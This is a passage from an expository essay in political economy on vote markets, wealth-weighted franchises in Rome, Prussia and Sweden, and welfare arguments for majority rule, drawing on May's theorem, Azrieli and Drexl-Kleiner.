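Another difficulty with selling votes for money is that the value of a vote depends on who holds the others. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, show this with three voters. Maud and Mary favour one option, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve favours the other, which is worth 30 to her. Eve loses a majority vote, although she has more at stake than the other two combined.

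If Eve paid 13 to each of them for their votes, all three would be better off. But she already has one vote and needs only one more, so she has no reason to pay for both. Suppose she buys Maud's vote for 11. Mary's vote is now worthless, since Eve has two of the three, and Mary would sell it for any positive amount. A market price has to make the number of votes for sale equal the number people want to buy, and here no price does:

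- At any price where Eve buys one vote, the remaining voter also wants to sell.
- At a price of 30 or more, Maud and Mary both want to sell and Eve doesn't want to buy.
- At a lower price with no trade, Eve still wants to buy.
- At a price of zero, Eve wants a vote and nobody has a reason to supply one.

The problem remains even if voters don't know each other's sides and each thinks the others are equally likely to be on either. With one vote each, a voter gets her way three times out of four, because she loses only if both of the others disagree with her. If she buys a second vote she always gets her way, and if she sells hers to someone else she gets it half the time. Gaining or losing a vote thus changes her chances by a quarter, which is worth 7.5 to Eve and 2.5 to Maud, a quarter of their stakes. Eve wants to buy at any price below 7.5 and Maud wants to sell at any price above 2.5,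 so no price keeps everyone content with one vote. Once somebody has two votes, the third is worthless again.

Casella and colleagues get around this by using a weaker condition, ex ante equilibrium, in which voters may choose at random between buying and selling, and supply has to equal demand only on average. If too many people end up on one side of the market, a lottery decides who gets to trade.

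With uncertain sides, the equilibrium price in the example is 3. Maud offers to sell, Eve tries to buy, and Mary tosses a coin to choose between buying and selling. Mary is indifferent because either choice gives her 7.5 on average. If she tries to buy, she has an even chance of getting Maud's vote, which leaves her with 12 − 3 = 9. Otherwise Eve gets the vote and decides the outcome, and Mary can expect 6. If Mary tries to sell, Eve will decide, so Mary can expect 6 from the decision, plus an even chance of being paid 3.

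One person always ends up with two of the three votes and so controls the decision. When Mary sells, that person is Eve, who gets a second vote from Mary or Maud. When Mary buys, she and Eve are equally likely to get Maud's vote. Eve therefore controls the decision three-quarters of the time, and Mary controls it the rest.

Whether the market improves on a headcount depends on how much Eve cares. If Maud and Mary do oppose her, a headcount yields a total of 22. The market yields 30 when Eve decides and 22 when Mary does, or 28 on average, and the payments cancel out. If Eve's value were 15 instead of 30, everyone would behave the same way, because the price depends on Mary's value and Eve's would still be the highest. But the market's average would fall to 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 22 = 16.75, below the 22 from a headcount.

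The example also favours the market by putting Eve in a minority of one. Averaged over all the ways the three could line up, a headcount yields 39 and the market 38.75, even when Eve's value is 30. Her value would have to be above 32 for the market to yield more.

### Larger markets

Casella and colleagues proved that a similar equilibrium exists for any odd number of voters, n, when each is equally likely to favour either option, all have different values, and nobody minds risk. The proof also assumes that an order for several votes is filled completely or not at all. All but two voters offer to sell. The voter with the highest value tries to buy enough votes for a majority, and the voter with the second-highest value randomises between doing the same and selling. When the top two values are very close, both may randomise, and the chance that nobody trades is at most 1/(n + 1)². Any trade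 leaves one person with a majority. Nobody wants just a few extra votes, because they are useless if somebody else has a majority. The market is therefore more or less an auction for the right to decide alone.

They then proved that, in a large enough group, this equilibrium gives lower expected welfare than a headcount. The theorem requires values to lie between fixed positive limits, although the lower limit can be zero if everyone's value is drawn independently from the same distribution. How much people care must also be unrelated to which side they are on.

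The market can do worse than a headcount because a single buyer replaces everyone else's influence. With 101 voters, a headcount gives each person about a 54% chance of getting her way. In the market the average is about 50.5%, because each voter has on average one chance in 101 of controlling the decision and otherwise depends on the buyer agreeing with her. The buyer cares more than most people, but she would have to care far more to make up for this. With 501 voters, the highest value anyone places on the outcome must be about 20 times the average of everyone outside the top two for the market to match a headcount. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the market does worse than a headcount in a group of any size.

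These results cover only one equilibrium, and for more than three voters, Casella and colleagues haven't ruled out others that involve trade. The case they cover also seems a strange test of a vote market, since its supporters usually worry about a known minority that keeps losing. Casella and Turban studied known minorities in *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* and found that only the most intense voter on each side tries to buy votes. According to Casella and Macé, the minority then wins more often than is efficient. In a very large market it wins about half the time, whether it makes up 10% of voters or 40%, and the market again does worse than a headcount.

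### What people did in the laboratory

Since most places prohibit vote trading, Casella and colleagues tested their theory on students at the California Institute of Technology in 2009. They ran four sessions with five people and four with nine. Each person had one vote, a randomly assigned side, and a private value of between 1 and 1,000 points for winning. Participants had two minutes to post offers and trade votes on a screen before the group voted. Each session had 20 rounds, with new values every five rounds.

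Vote prices were higher than the theory predicts for traders who don't mind risk, though they fell with experience. In six of the eight markets, the estimated long-run price was consistent with the theory after allowing for risk aversion. In groups of five, one of the two people who valued winning most gained a majority of the votes in 62.5% of rounds. This rose to 80% in the last five rounds of each session. That figure comes from only 20 rounds, but a statistical analysis of all the data also found that this outcome became more common over successive rounds.

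In groups of nine, where a buyer needed four extra votes, the figure was only 10% overall and 20% in the last five rounds. Casella and colleagues suspect that two minutes was too short for prices in the larger groups to settle.

The market gave significantly lower payoffs than a headcount whenever several people had values close to the highest. When one or two people cared far more than the rest, the market did slightly better, but the difference was significant in only one of four cases. In half of the markets, people did better than the theory predicted because they concentrated the votes less than it predicted. The evidence against vote markets is therefore strongest where trading follows the theory, and the experiment is weak evidence about electorates of thousands.

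Other rules for trading can give better results. Casella and Macé describe a proposal by Tomas Philipson and James Snyder in which a manager arranges the trades and goes ahead only if everyone in the majority agrees to sell. Eve would then have to pay both Maud and Mary, so no opponent could lose without compensation. But this requirement also blocks some good trades. The sellers share the money equally, so if Eve's value were 23, she could offer them at most 11.5 each and Mary would refuse, although Eve has more at stake than the two combined.

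In another experiment they review, two people faced a majority of three. The group did better than under a headcount when the leaders of the two sides bargained with each other, but worse when individuals traded freely. Another option is to let the outcome shift in proportion to the votes on each side, so that nobody gains complete control by passing 50%. In one model of this kind, where people don't know one another's preferences, trade leaves no voter worse off on average. Proportional outcomes might suit dividing a budget, but they can't work for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to build a bridge.

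### When parties do the buying

In a real election, most of the buyers would probably be parties or candidates. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns offering a price per vote and must pay for the votes they get even if they lose. Voters sell to the higher bidder, because in a large electorate a single vote hardly ever changes the result. The party that values winning more wins, whatever the voters want, and pays voters almost nothing.

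In one example, two of three voters prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and prices must be whole numbers. Y buys two votes at 1 each and wins. X doesn't bid because Y would go as high as 2 per vote, which X can't match, so X would pay for a vote and still lose. If the parties could only promise to pay voters after winning, X would win instead. Y would have to promise at least 3 to win over the voter who prefers X by 2.1, and X could keep her for less.

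If the parties have limited budgets, the one with more money wins. Dekel and colleagues don't claim that this always lowers welfare, since simple voting also ignores how strongly voters care. Vote buying would work well if each party valued winning in proportion to its supporters' stakes. But a party's leaders may value winning for the profit they can make from office, and then the price of votes is a poor measure of anyone else's welfare.

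Freiman finds low prices reassuring, because poor people are then less likely to receive offers too large to refuse. In a race for county commissioner in Dodge County, Georgia, votes sold illegally for $20 to $40 each, even though the winner's margin was only 31 votes out of about 11,000. But low prices also make elections cheap to buy. Paying sixteen of the winner's voters $40 each to switch sides would have reversed that result for $640.

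### The tyranny of wealth

The failures described so far can occur even when wealth is equal. Casella and Macé set unequal budgets aside when they discuss trade between voters, and consider them only for quadratic voting, which follows willingness to pay rather than welfare.

Unequal wealth would give richer voters more control in Casella and colleagues' market even when they care no more about the outcome, at least when payments are small compared with what people own. Suppose a committee has two teachers with $100,000 each and a surgeon with $1,000,000. All three have almost the same welfare at stake, but the teachers would pay $90 and $100 to get their way, while the surgeon would pay $1,000. At the equilibrium price of $25 a vote, the surgeon controls the decision three-quarters of the time.

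Critics such as the philosopher Debra Satz object that rich people can more easily afford to buy votes and poor people have more reason to sell them. Freiman replies that money already buys influence in democracies that ban vote sales. If redistribution and spending limits can control campaign money, they should be able to control vote buying too. A limit on purchases might be easier to enforce than campaign finance law, since officials could refuse to count any votes above the limit.

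Archer and Wilson (2014), in *Against Vote Markets*, raise three problems with this reply. First, the ban on selling votes may itself be one of the rules that limit the influence of money, so we can't assume the others would work as well without it. Second, public funding could even out what parties spend on campaigns, but it would not do the same in a vote market. Even if the state gave every citizen an equal sum for buying votes, an offer of $50 would still tempt a poor person more than a rich one. Third, some political inequality may be justified to protect free speech, but they see no comparable value that requires a market in votes.

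Their point about the pressure to sell is the most damaging. With logarithmic welfare, $50 is worth ten times as much to the teacher as to the surgeon, however much each is allowed to spend. Freiman's suggested cap on the price of a vote would make offers less tempting, but it would also make votes cheaper for anyone who wants to buy many of them.

Taylor (2017), in *Markets in Votes and the Tyranny of Wealth*, thought that critics had accepted the objection about unequal wealth too quickly, and proposed restrictions on the market to meet it. In a society of 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each, the price of a vote would be 0.01% of the seller's wealth. A poor person would get $1, a middle-class person $50 and a rich person $10,000. If welfare is logarithmic in wealth, each payment would add the same amount to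 the seller's welfare. Buyers would have to take votes in packages that match the population, with three from poor people, six from middle-class people and one from a rich person. At least two buyers with equal budgets would have to compete, so that sellers have a reason to choose between them on policy.

These rules address the pressure to sell much better than the power to buy. A package costs $3 + $300 + $10,000 = $10,303, which is more than a poor person owns. One rich person could buy all ten packages for $103,030, or about 0.1% of her wealth. Eleven poor people would have to give up nearly everything they own to raise the same amount.

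Equal budgets don't solve this if the only parties with money represent different groups of rich people. Poor sellers could then choose between buyers, but none of the buyers would represent them. Requiring every party to have the same budget would exclude those that couldn't raise the money. The state could probably prevent the rich from taking over with enough rules, such as limits on donations, low caps on budgets or public funding for vote purchases.

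Critics of Taylor's scheme argue that it leaves little of the case for a market. Fixed prices show only whether a seller values her vote above or below a certain amount. If only parties can buy, a citizen who cares intensely can't get more votes. If sellers choose the party they agree with, parties pay for support they would mostly have had for free, and public funding makes taxpayers pay for it. Supporters therefore face a dilemma, because the restrictions needed to stop wealth from dominating also remove most of the market's benefits. This is a convincing reply to Taylor's scheme. It doesn't prove that every set of rules would fail, but nobody in this exchange has proposed one that avoids this dilemma.

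### Objections that would survive equal wealth

Taylor does not advocate vote markets in general. *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options* disputes Freiman's argument from liberty by pointing out that more options don't always make a person more autonomous. Selling a vote is an option that can leave the seller with less control later.

Sandel and Satz object instead that citizens should use their votes for the common good. Freiman accepts that this may be a sound moral ideal but doubts that it can justify a law, since a farmer who votes for subsidies out of self-interest also violates it. One could answer that the state can detect a payment without inspecting the farmer's motives. Freiman replies that officials could also discard votes for policies that fail some test of the public interest without intruding on anyone, and most democrats would still object. But the cases aren't quite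 alike, because discarding those votes requires the state to judge which policies are good, while a ban on sales applies to every policy equally.

*Vote Markets, Democracy and Relational Egalitarianism* (2022) argues that the best explanation of what is wrong with vote markets is that citizens should treat one another's views about collective decisions as having equal authority. If that is right, a vote market could be objectionable even among equally wealthy people.

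## The case for votes in proportion to property, taxes or shares

States gave extra votes to people who owned more or paid more tax long before economists thought of putting a price on votes. Defenders of this older kind of money-weighted voting have used three arguments, often in the same speech.

### Stake, competence and protection

The first argument is that people with more at stake should have more say. At the Putney Debates of 1647, where English soldiers argued with their officers about who should vote, Henry Ireton wanted to limit the vote to men with a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom. He meant landowners and members of trading corporations, who couldn't easily leave if the government ruined the country. A later version of the argument is that those who pay for public spending should control it.

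The second argument is about competence. In 1765 the jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor men would vote as someone else told them to. John Stuart Mill also wanted votes to reflect competence, but his proposal gives little support to basing votes on wealth. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he suggested extra votes for educated people. He accepted occupation as rough evidence of education but objected to using property. He wanted even the poorest person to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and he wanted to limit the extra votes so that educated people couldn't outvote everyone else for their own benefit.

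The third argument is that a propertied minority needs protection from a poorer majority that could vote to take what it owns. James Madison made this case for the US Senate at the Constitutional Convention in 1787. This argument supports much less than the other two, because a minority that fears confiscation needs only the power to block it, not extra votes on where to put a road or enough votes to cut its own taxes.

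### Rome, Prussia and Sweden

The Roman centuriate assembly, which elected senior magistrates, divided citizens by wealth into 193 voting units called centuries. Each century had one vote, which its members decided by majority. In the traditional account of the early system, the cavalry had 18 centuries and the richest class of infantry had 80, so together they had a majority if they agreed. Citizens with almost no property shared a single century. Cicero praised the arrangement for giving the most weight to those with the most interest in the state's welfare.

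Prussia weighted votes by taxes. *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise* (Becker and Hornung, 2020) describes how officials ranked male taxpayers aged 24 or over by the direct taxes they paid, then divided them into three classes that each paid a third of the total. Each class elected the same number of delegates by a show of hands, and the delegates elected the members of parliament. On average, fewer than 5% of voters were in the first class, and each of them had about 17.5 times as much voting power as a third-class voter.

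In one ward in the county of Belgard in 1861, the first class had two men, the second had two and the third had 160, so each man in the first class had as much influence as eighty in the third. The classes also didn't follow taxes very closely. In a ward in Schleiden, three men paid 270 thalers each. Two of them made up the first class, but the other was in the second class with ten other people, so he had less than a fifth of the influence of either man in the first.

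Swedish municipalities came closer to exact proportionality. According to *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education* (Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors, 2021), an 1862 law gave all local taxpayers, including companies, a vote, and parliament made votes proportional to taxable income a year later. A typical rural municipality in 1871 had 1,540 inhabitants, of whom 156 could vote. In 54 municipalities, a single taxpayer held a majority of the votes. One company had 87,974 votes in 1900, when the average taxpayer had about 50.

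Lindgren and colleagues write that there was no upper limit on votes, but Project Runeberg's *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, a handbook with figures for 1900, gives a rural limit of 5,000 votes or a tenth of the municipality's total. A cap may have been introduced late in the period. The 1862 law guaranteed votes to tenants to stop large landowners from holding majorities. Uppenberg and Olsson, in *Under the Landlord’s Thumb. Municipalities and Local Elites in Sweden 1862–1900*, studied tenants' contracts, appeals to the king and the minutes of local meetings, and found that landlords didn't trust deference alone to keep them in power. Tax-weighted local votes lasted until 1918, according to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016).

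### What the weighted votes did to policy

Swedish landowners relied on child labour and mostly opposed spending on schools, while industrialists wanted educated workers. Lindgren and colleagues used this conflict to study school spending in 2,193 rural municipalities from 1881 to 1909. Since votes rose with income, places where industrialists had more votes might have spent more because they were richer. The researchers therefore looked for a change at the point where non-farm interests passed half of the votes. Spending per head rose with the non-farm share of votes above that point, with no detectable effect below it. The researchers also followed municipalities over time and found no sign that spending had started to rise before the votes shifted.

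They conclude that spending was 90–120% higher where non-farm interests held all the votes than where landowners had a majority. That figure looks about twice too high. Their estimates of 0.65 and 0.8, in logarithms, are for a rise of 100 percentage points in the non-farm share above one half, but that share can rise only 50 points from there. Halving the estimates puts spending roughly 40–50% higher, which is still a large difference.

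Andersson and Berger (2016), in *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden*, give a more favourable picture of the landed elite. They compared 1,150 rural municipalities in the early 1870s and found that school spending per taxpayer was 43% higher where at least one voter held more than 10% of the votes. The gap shrank but remained after they allowed for income and land values. Most votes came from land, so many of these voters were probably landowners. Andersson and Berger suggest that these voters paid for schools to keep order among the rural poor.

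The two studies are hard to reconcile. Lindgren and colleagues could distinguish landowners' votes from industrialists' and track how the balance changed, whereas Andersson and Berger had data from a single period and couldn't tell which kind of voter was dominant. The first study is therefore better evidence on who wanted schools, at least after 1881. Every rural municipality used weighted votes after the reform, so neither study compares them with equal votes, and we can't tell from either whether Swedish children would have had better schools if votes had been equal.

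The evidence on growth has the same limitation. Lindgren and Pettersson-Lidbom studied the effects of the reform on about 2,400 local governments from the 1860s to the 1910s. IFN's *2017 newsletter no 2* (2017) reports that places where industrialists gained power invested more in railways, then moved away from farming and developed faster. They also had less coercive labour practices, although population grew faster where landowners kept control. The newsletter calls the reform a key factor in Sweden's rise from poverty. That is a bold claim because votes followed income, so a growing factory would have brought a town both more industrialist votes and more development.

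Becker and Hornung analysed 329 recorded votes in the Prussian parliament between 1867 and 1903. They found that members from constituencies where the three-class system made voting power more unequal voted more liberally, even after they allowed for industry, religion, literacy and the concentration of land. The link was stronger in areas with many large firms, whose owners had moved into the first class as their incomes rose. Historians have usually held instead that the system served conservative landowners.

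Liberal members of Prussia's parliament opposed fees in public primary schools and supported a canal that would have brought in cheaper grain, but they also wanted lighter taxes on income from shares. The Social Democrats, who spoke for many workers, won no seats until 1908. In Prussia, as in Sweden, weighted votes seem to have helped poorer people when the group with the most votes happened to want something that poorer people also needed.

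### When unequal weights are best

*The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) makes the argument from stakes precise. It considers a group choosing between options A and B. Nobody knows exactly how much each person cares, but the designer of the voting rule knows person i's average intensity, which is a_i when they prefer A and b_i when they prefer B. Each person's preference is statistically independent of everyone else's.

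After the vote, the best estimate of each A supporter's gain from A is a_i, and the best estimate of each B supporter's loss is b_i. The group should therefore choose A if

sum of a_i over A's supporters > sum of b_i over B's supporters

If a person cares equally on average whichever side they are on, a_i and b_i are equal, and their shared value is the person's best voting weight. Independence matters because it means other people's votes give no information about how much this person cares. Without it, the best weight could depend on who else was on the same side.

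Suppose three people have average stakes of 3, 1 and 1, and each is equally likely to favour either of two options. The first person should decide alone, since 3 is more than 1 + 1. If people gain their stake when they get their way and lose it when they don't, the expected total is 3 under this rule and 2.5 under a headcount, so equal votes lose a sixth of the possible benefit. Azrieli calls this loss the price of "one person, one vote". When everyone has the same probability of favouring a given option, the loss rises as stakes become more unequal. In the most extreme case, where only one voter has any stake, equal votes among 10,000 people lose about 99% of the benefit.

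Azrieli measures intensity as willingness to pay, so his weights are best by the efficiency criterion. The same algebra applies when intensity is measured in welfare, but the weights can be very different. The teacher with $100,000 and the surgeon with $1,000,000 cared equally about the park, so their weights are equal in welfare, although the surgeon's is ten times the teacher's in dollars.

### Does wealth measure the stake?

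Taxes look like the best case for wealth-based votes. Suppose the group is voting on a 1% tax on everyone's wealth. The teacher would pay $1,000 and the surgeon $10,000, so the surgeon seems to have ten times as much at stake. But if welfare is the logarithm of wealth W, a tax at rate t costs each of them

ln(W) − ln(W(1 − t)) = −ln(1 − t)

A 1% tax lowers both people's welfare by about 0.01 units, regardless of their wealth, so they should have equal votes if they also benefit equally from what the tax pays for.

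This result depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. The table shows the surgeon's welfare loss from the same small percentage tax, relative to the teacher's, under other assumptions about the marginal utility of money.

| Marginal utility of money | Surgeon's loss relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 10 times |
| Falls with the square root of wealth | 3.2 times |
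| Falls in proportion to wealth (logarithmic) | Equal |
| Falls with the square of wealth | One tenth |

Votes in full proportion to wealth are right only in the first row, where an extra dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to someone with nothing. If marginal utility falls more slowly than in the logarithmic case, the rich should have some extra votes, but fewer than in proportion to their wealth. If it falls faster, the poor should have more votes than the rich.

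Each voter's stake also depends on the kind of tax. A flat charge of $1,000 per person would reduce the teacher's welfare about ten times as much as the surgeon's. A tax that took half of all wealth above $500,000 would cost the surgeon $250,000 and the teacher nothing. The surgeon would then have a very large stake, and the argument from protection is about proposals like this. But a fixed weight that suited this vote would also apply to votes on policing, schools and war, where a rich person may have no more at stake than anyone else. The rich have less at stake in some of these votes. For example, they can pay for a private school if the public one closes.

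Giving people the wrong voting weights can substantially reduce expected welfare. In *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, Kikuchi (2022) studied committees whose members represent groups of different sizes, assuming that the groups' preferences are independent and equally likely to lean either way. In a large committee, expected welfare then rises with a measure of how close the weights are to being proportional to group size. The same mathematics applies to individuals with different stakes. For example, if ninety teachers and ten surgeons each have the same welfare at stake, votes proportional to wealth produce a little under 60% of the expected benefit of equal votes.

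### Why companies are different

Ownership measures a voter's stake much better in a company than in a town. In *Voting in Shareholders Meetings*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2021) assume that each shareholder's gain or loss from a proposal is proportional to their shares. If a merger adds $1 million to a company's value, someone with 10% of the shares gains $100,000 and someone with 0.1% gains $1,000. A dollar may still add more to one shareholder's welfare than to another's, but this matters less than in a town, because a merger that is good for one shareholder is usually good for all of them.

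If everyone wants the same thing, though, it isn't obvious that large shareholders need more votes. Shareholders then disagree mainly because they have different information. Bouton and colleagues show that the distribution of votes doesn't affect how well a meeting can use that information, as long as everyone has at least one vote and can cast any fraction of it. Well-informed shareholders can then cast a larger fraction of a vote than those who are unsure. Nineteenth-century companies often limited the votes of large shareholders, and many gave each person one vote.

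The better argument for one share, one vote is that anyone who wants control has to buy a large part of the company, which gives them an incentive to avoid mistakes because they bear a large part of the cost. Shareholders who dislike the management can also sell their shares in minutes, whereas citizens may have to give up their homes and jobs to get away from a government. Selling doesn't protect shareholders completely, because the share price will already have fallen if other investors expect a bad decision.

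The incentive weakens when a shareholder's share of the votes exceeds her share of the company. Some companies have two classes of shares, one with more votes than the other. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and her shares carry ten votes each, while all the others carry one. She has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else. She could approve a deal that costs the company $10 million and brings her other business $2 million. She would bear $1 million of the cost and gain $1 million overall, while the other shareholders would lose $9 million. Stephen Cox and Dianne Roden compared the two classes at 98 American companies between 1984 and 1999, and found that shares with more votes cost about 8% more on average. Investors evidently expected control to be worth something beyond the dividends.

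Financial contracts can separate votes from ownership without a second class of shares. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry bought a large stake in the drug company Mylan, then used swaps to remove most of its exposure to Mylan's share price while keeping the votes. Perry also owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan had offered to buy at a premium, so Perry stood to gain if Mylan paid too much. Even without such contracts, workers and neighbours may have a great deal at stake in a factory closure but no votes. Some online organisations have copied the company rule by giving one vote for each digital token a person holds.

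### Power that follows stakes instead of wealth

One can accept the argument from stakes and still reject votes in proportion to wealth. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. The weights would change from one decision to the next, and poor people would often have larger weights than rich people. If a city is considering closing a free clinic, a patient who can't afford another doctor has far more at stake than a millionaire who would save $40 in tax. Votes in proportion to tax would still give the millionaire more power over the decision.

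Their proposal fits Azrieli's result better than any of the historical systems do, but it conflicts with the view that citizens have a claim to an equal say whatever their stakes. It also needs someone to measure the stakes, which is easiest when they depend on something that officials can check and people can't easily fake, such as an address. Azrieli mentions a community choosing between two sites for a park, where people who live near either site have the most to gain or lose, and countries that restrict voting by citizens who live abroad. Officials would find it much harder to check how badly someone needs the clinic, and everybody who wants it to stay open would have a reason to exaggerate.

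## The welfare case for one person, one vote

Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes works well only if someone can measure those stakes. When nobody can, equal votes may produce the best decisions available. This defence depends entirely on results, not on equality as an ideal, so it fails wherever another rule would produce better decisions.

### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Let d_i be +1 if person i prefers the proposal, −1 if she prefers the status quo and 0 if she is indifferent. A rule turns everyone's d_i into approval, rejection or a tie. The conditions are:

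- The rule gives an answer whatever people prefer.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two people swap preferences.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the proposal is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, it wins.

The only rule that meets these conditions approves the proposal when the sum of d_i is positive, rejects it when the sum is negative and declares a tie at zero. Under anonymity, only the number of people on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing everyone's preference doesn't change them, so neutrality requires a tie. One more supporter breaks the tie in favor of the proposal, and further supporters can't reverse the approval.

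This doesn't show that majority rule is good for welfare. The anonymity condition assumes equal treatment of voters, and d_i doesn't measure how much they care about the outcome. In the park vote, majority rule meets all four conditions but still costs the town $978,000.

### Equal votes when nobody knows the stakes

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule a person would want for a committee if she didn't know what it would vote on or which side she would take. He assumed that she would want the best chance of getting her way. The same year, Michael Taylor proved that under this assumption she should choose majority rule.

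The Rae–Taylor theorem assumes that members decide independently and that each has the same probability of favouring a proposal, so nobody can expect to lose more often than anyone else. If k of n members favour a proposal, approving it satisfies k people and rejecting it satisfies n − k. Majority rule always satisfies the larger number, which gives each member

chance of getting her way = (average of max(k, n − k)) / n

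No other voting rule gives members a higher average chance of getting the outcome they favor than majority rule with one vote each. In a committee of five whose members vote independently and are equally likely to take either side, that chance is 69% under majority rule, but only 53% if proposals need unanimous support.

People can get their way often and still do badly if they win on trivial matters and lose on important ones. If everyone has the same amount u at stake, though, the welfare sum is u × (k − (n − k)), which is positive exactly when supporters are in the majority. If stakes differ but nobody knows who has the large ones, the group can use averages. Let G be the expected gain of a supporter and L the expected loss of an opponent. Approving the proposal then raises expected welfare if

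kG > (n − k)L, or k > n × L / (G + L)

When G and L are equal, the threshold is a simple majority. If opponents typically lose three times as much as supporters gain, a proposal should need three-quarters of the votes. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) give the modern version of this result in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*. If everyone's stake is drawn independently from the same distribution, no truthful rule without payments gives higher expected welfare than this threshold, even if people can report how much they care.

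The park vote shows how much the right threshold depends on G and L. If the town had known that supporters would gain about $100 each and opponents would lose about $2, it should have required only 412 votes out of 21,000. But the town would need a new threshold for each project, and someone would have to estimate G and L each time.

Even with the right threshold, a headcount misses some of the possible benefit. Suppose a large group is equally likely to lean either way, and people's stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A headcount then improves on a coin toss by about 87% as much as a decision made with full knowledge of everyone's stakes. If one person in a hundred cares 100 times as much as the others, the figure falls to about 20%. Equal votes therefore substitute well for measuring intensity when most stakes are similar, but poorly when a few people hold nearly all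 of the total stake.

Similar results hold for more than two options. Some voting rules elect any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Pivato (2014) showed that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences arise, a large population using any of these rules will very probably choose the option with the highest total welfare.

### Why charging for votes can waste more than it gains

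A supporter of priced voting could reply that payments would reveal the missing information. Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, tested this by counting money that leaves the group as a loss. They consider a yes-or-no decision in which a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and impose four requirements on the rule:

- The group receives no outside subsidy, so total payments to members can't exceed zero.
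- Honest reporting is each person's best choice whatever the others report.
- The decision doesn't depend on who made which report.
- Nobody would do better by staying out and leaving the decision to the others.

Under these requirements, the group can never give any of the money back. A person's refund can't depend on her own report, or she would have a reason to lie. But whatever the others report, she could make some report that leaves nobody pivotal, and then nobody would pay anything and there would be no money for a refund. Since her refund must be the same whatever she reports, it has to be zero.

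Any rule that responds to intensity therefore loses money, and the only rules that lose none are majority rules with some threshold. Drexl and Kleiner proved that one of these majority rules also gives the highest expected welfare, provided stakes are independent draws from a "regular" distribution. A distribution is regular if, among people who gain at least x, the share who gain very close to x doesn't fall as x rises, and likewise for losses. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular.

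Suppose everyone else's reports are fixed. A rule that gives people no reason to misreport their values then sets a cutoff for each person, and the proposal passes if her value is above it. If the cutoff is positive, she pays that amount when the proposal passes. Raising the cutoff slightly can prevent a bad approval when her value is close to it, but makes her pay more whenever her value is higher. If the distribution of values is regular and a small increase is worthwhile, so is every further increase. The best cutoff is therefore either zero or so high that she never reaches it, and either way the outcome doesn't depend on how much she cares.

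In one example, two people have values for a proposal spread evenly between −3 and 3. If someone could see these values, the best decisions would give an expected total of 1. The pivot mechanism makes the same decisions but loses half of this total in payments, leaving 0.5. Requiring both people to agree gives 0.75, even though it sometimes rejects a proposal worth accepting.

In an evenly balanced vote, the money lost to the pivot mechanism's charges approaches half of the possible gain from deciding well as the group grows, however unequal the stakes are. Tideman and Tullock thought this loss would hardly matter in large groups. It is tiny per person, but so is the possible gain. A headcount keeps 87% of that gain when stakes are spread evenly, which is much better than the pivot mechanism does. But if one person in a hundred cares very intensely, a headcount keeps only 20%, much less than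 the pivot mechanism.

Drexl and Kleiner also describe cases that favor the pivot mechanism. In one, the two sides are usually about equal in number, but sometimes the supporters care more and sometimes the opponents do. No single threshold suits both situations, and in a large enough group the pivot mechanism does better than any threshold. It is also best when the distribution is the reverse of regular, with a long tail of people who have very large stakes.

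This exception matters when wealth is unequal. Wealth has a long upper tail, so willingness to pay probably does too, and in that case the pivot mechanism may well give the highest total in dollars. But that total measures welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. In an unequal society, the people in the tail may be willing to pay more only because they are rich, so Drexl and Kleiner's result doesn't settle which rule is better for welfare.

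### Why the result doesn't contradict quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl proved that quadratic voting, which returns the money to the voters, becomes efficient in large electorates. This is consistent with Drexl and Kleiner's result because quadratic voting doesn't meet their second requirement. Under quadratic voting, a person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do.

Economists have had an efficient solution under this weaker requirement since 1979, when Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, described a mechanism that keeps all the money in the group. Each person's payment depends on the expected harm of her report to others, instead of the actual harm. The disagreement is therefore over how much a designer can assume about voters' beliefs. Drexl and Kleiner's caution seems reasonable for an electorate of strangers, but it rules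 out mechanisms that might work tolerably well when people's estimates are only roughly right.

Drexl and Kleiner's conclusion also depends on excluding lotteries. A group of four could choose one member at random, let the other three use the pivot mechanism, and give her the money they pay. She has no influence on the decision, so the payment doesn't tempt her to lie. In their example with values between −3 and 3, this gives an expected total welfare of about 1.22, compared with 1.13 for the best voting rule. Everyone has the same chance of being excluded from the decision, though the person excluded might still object.

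### Agreements between voters

Two people can defeat the pivot mechanism by exaggerating together, as Ann and Bob did. In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) asked which rules can resist such agreements.

In an example based on theirs, ten people are considering a swimming pool that would cost each of them 4. Three value it at 10 and seven at 3, so it is worth 51 in total and costs 40. Under a version of the pivot mechanism that also covers the cost, the group builds the pool and everyone pays 4, so each of the seven loses 1. None of them can stop it alone, because a single report of zero only lowers the total to 48. But if all seven agree to report zero, the total falls to 30, the group doesn't build the pool, and nobody pays. None of them would then gain by reporting honestly, so the agreement needs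 no enforcement.

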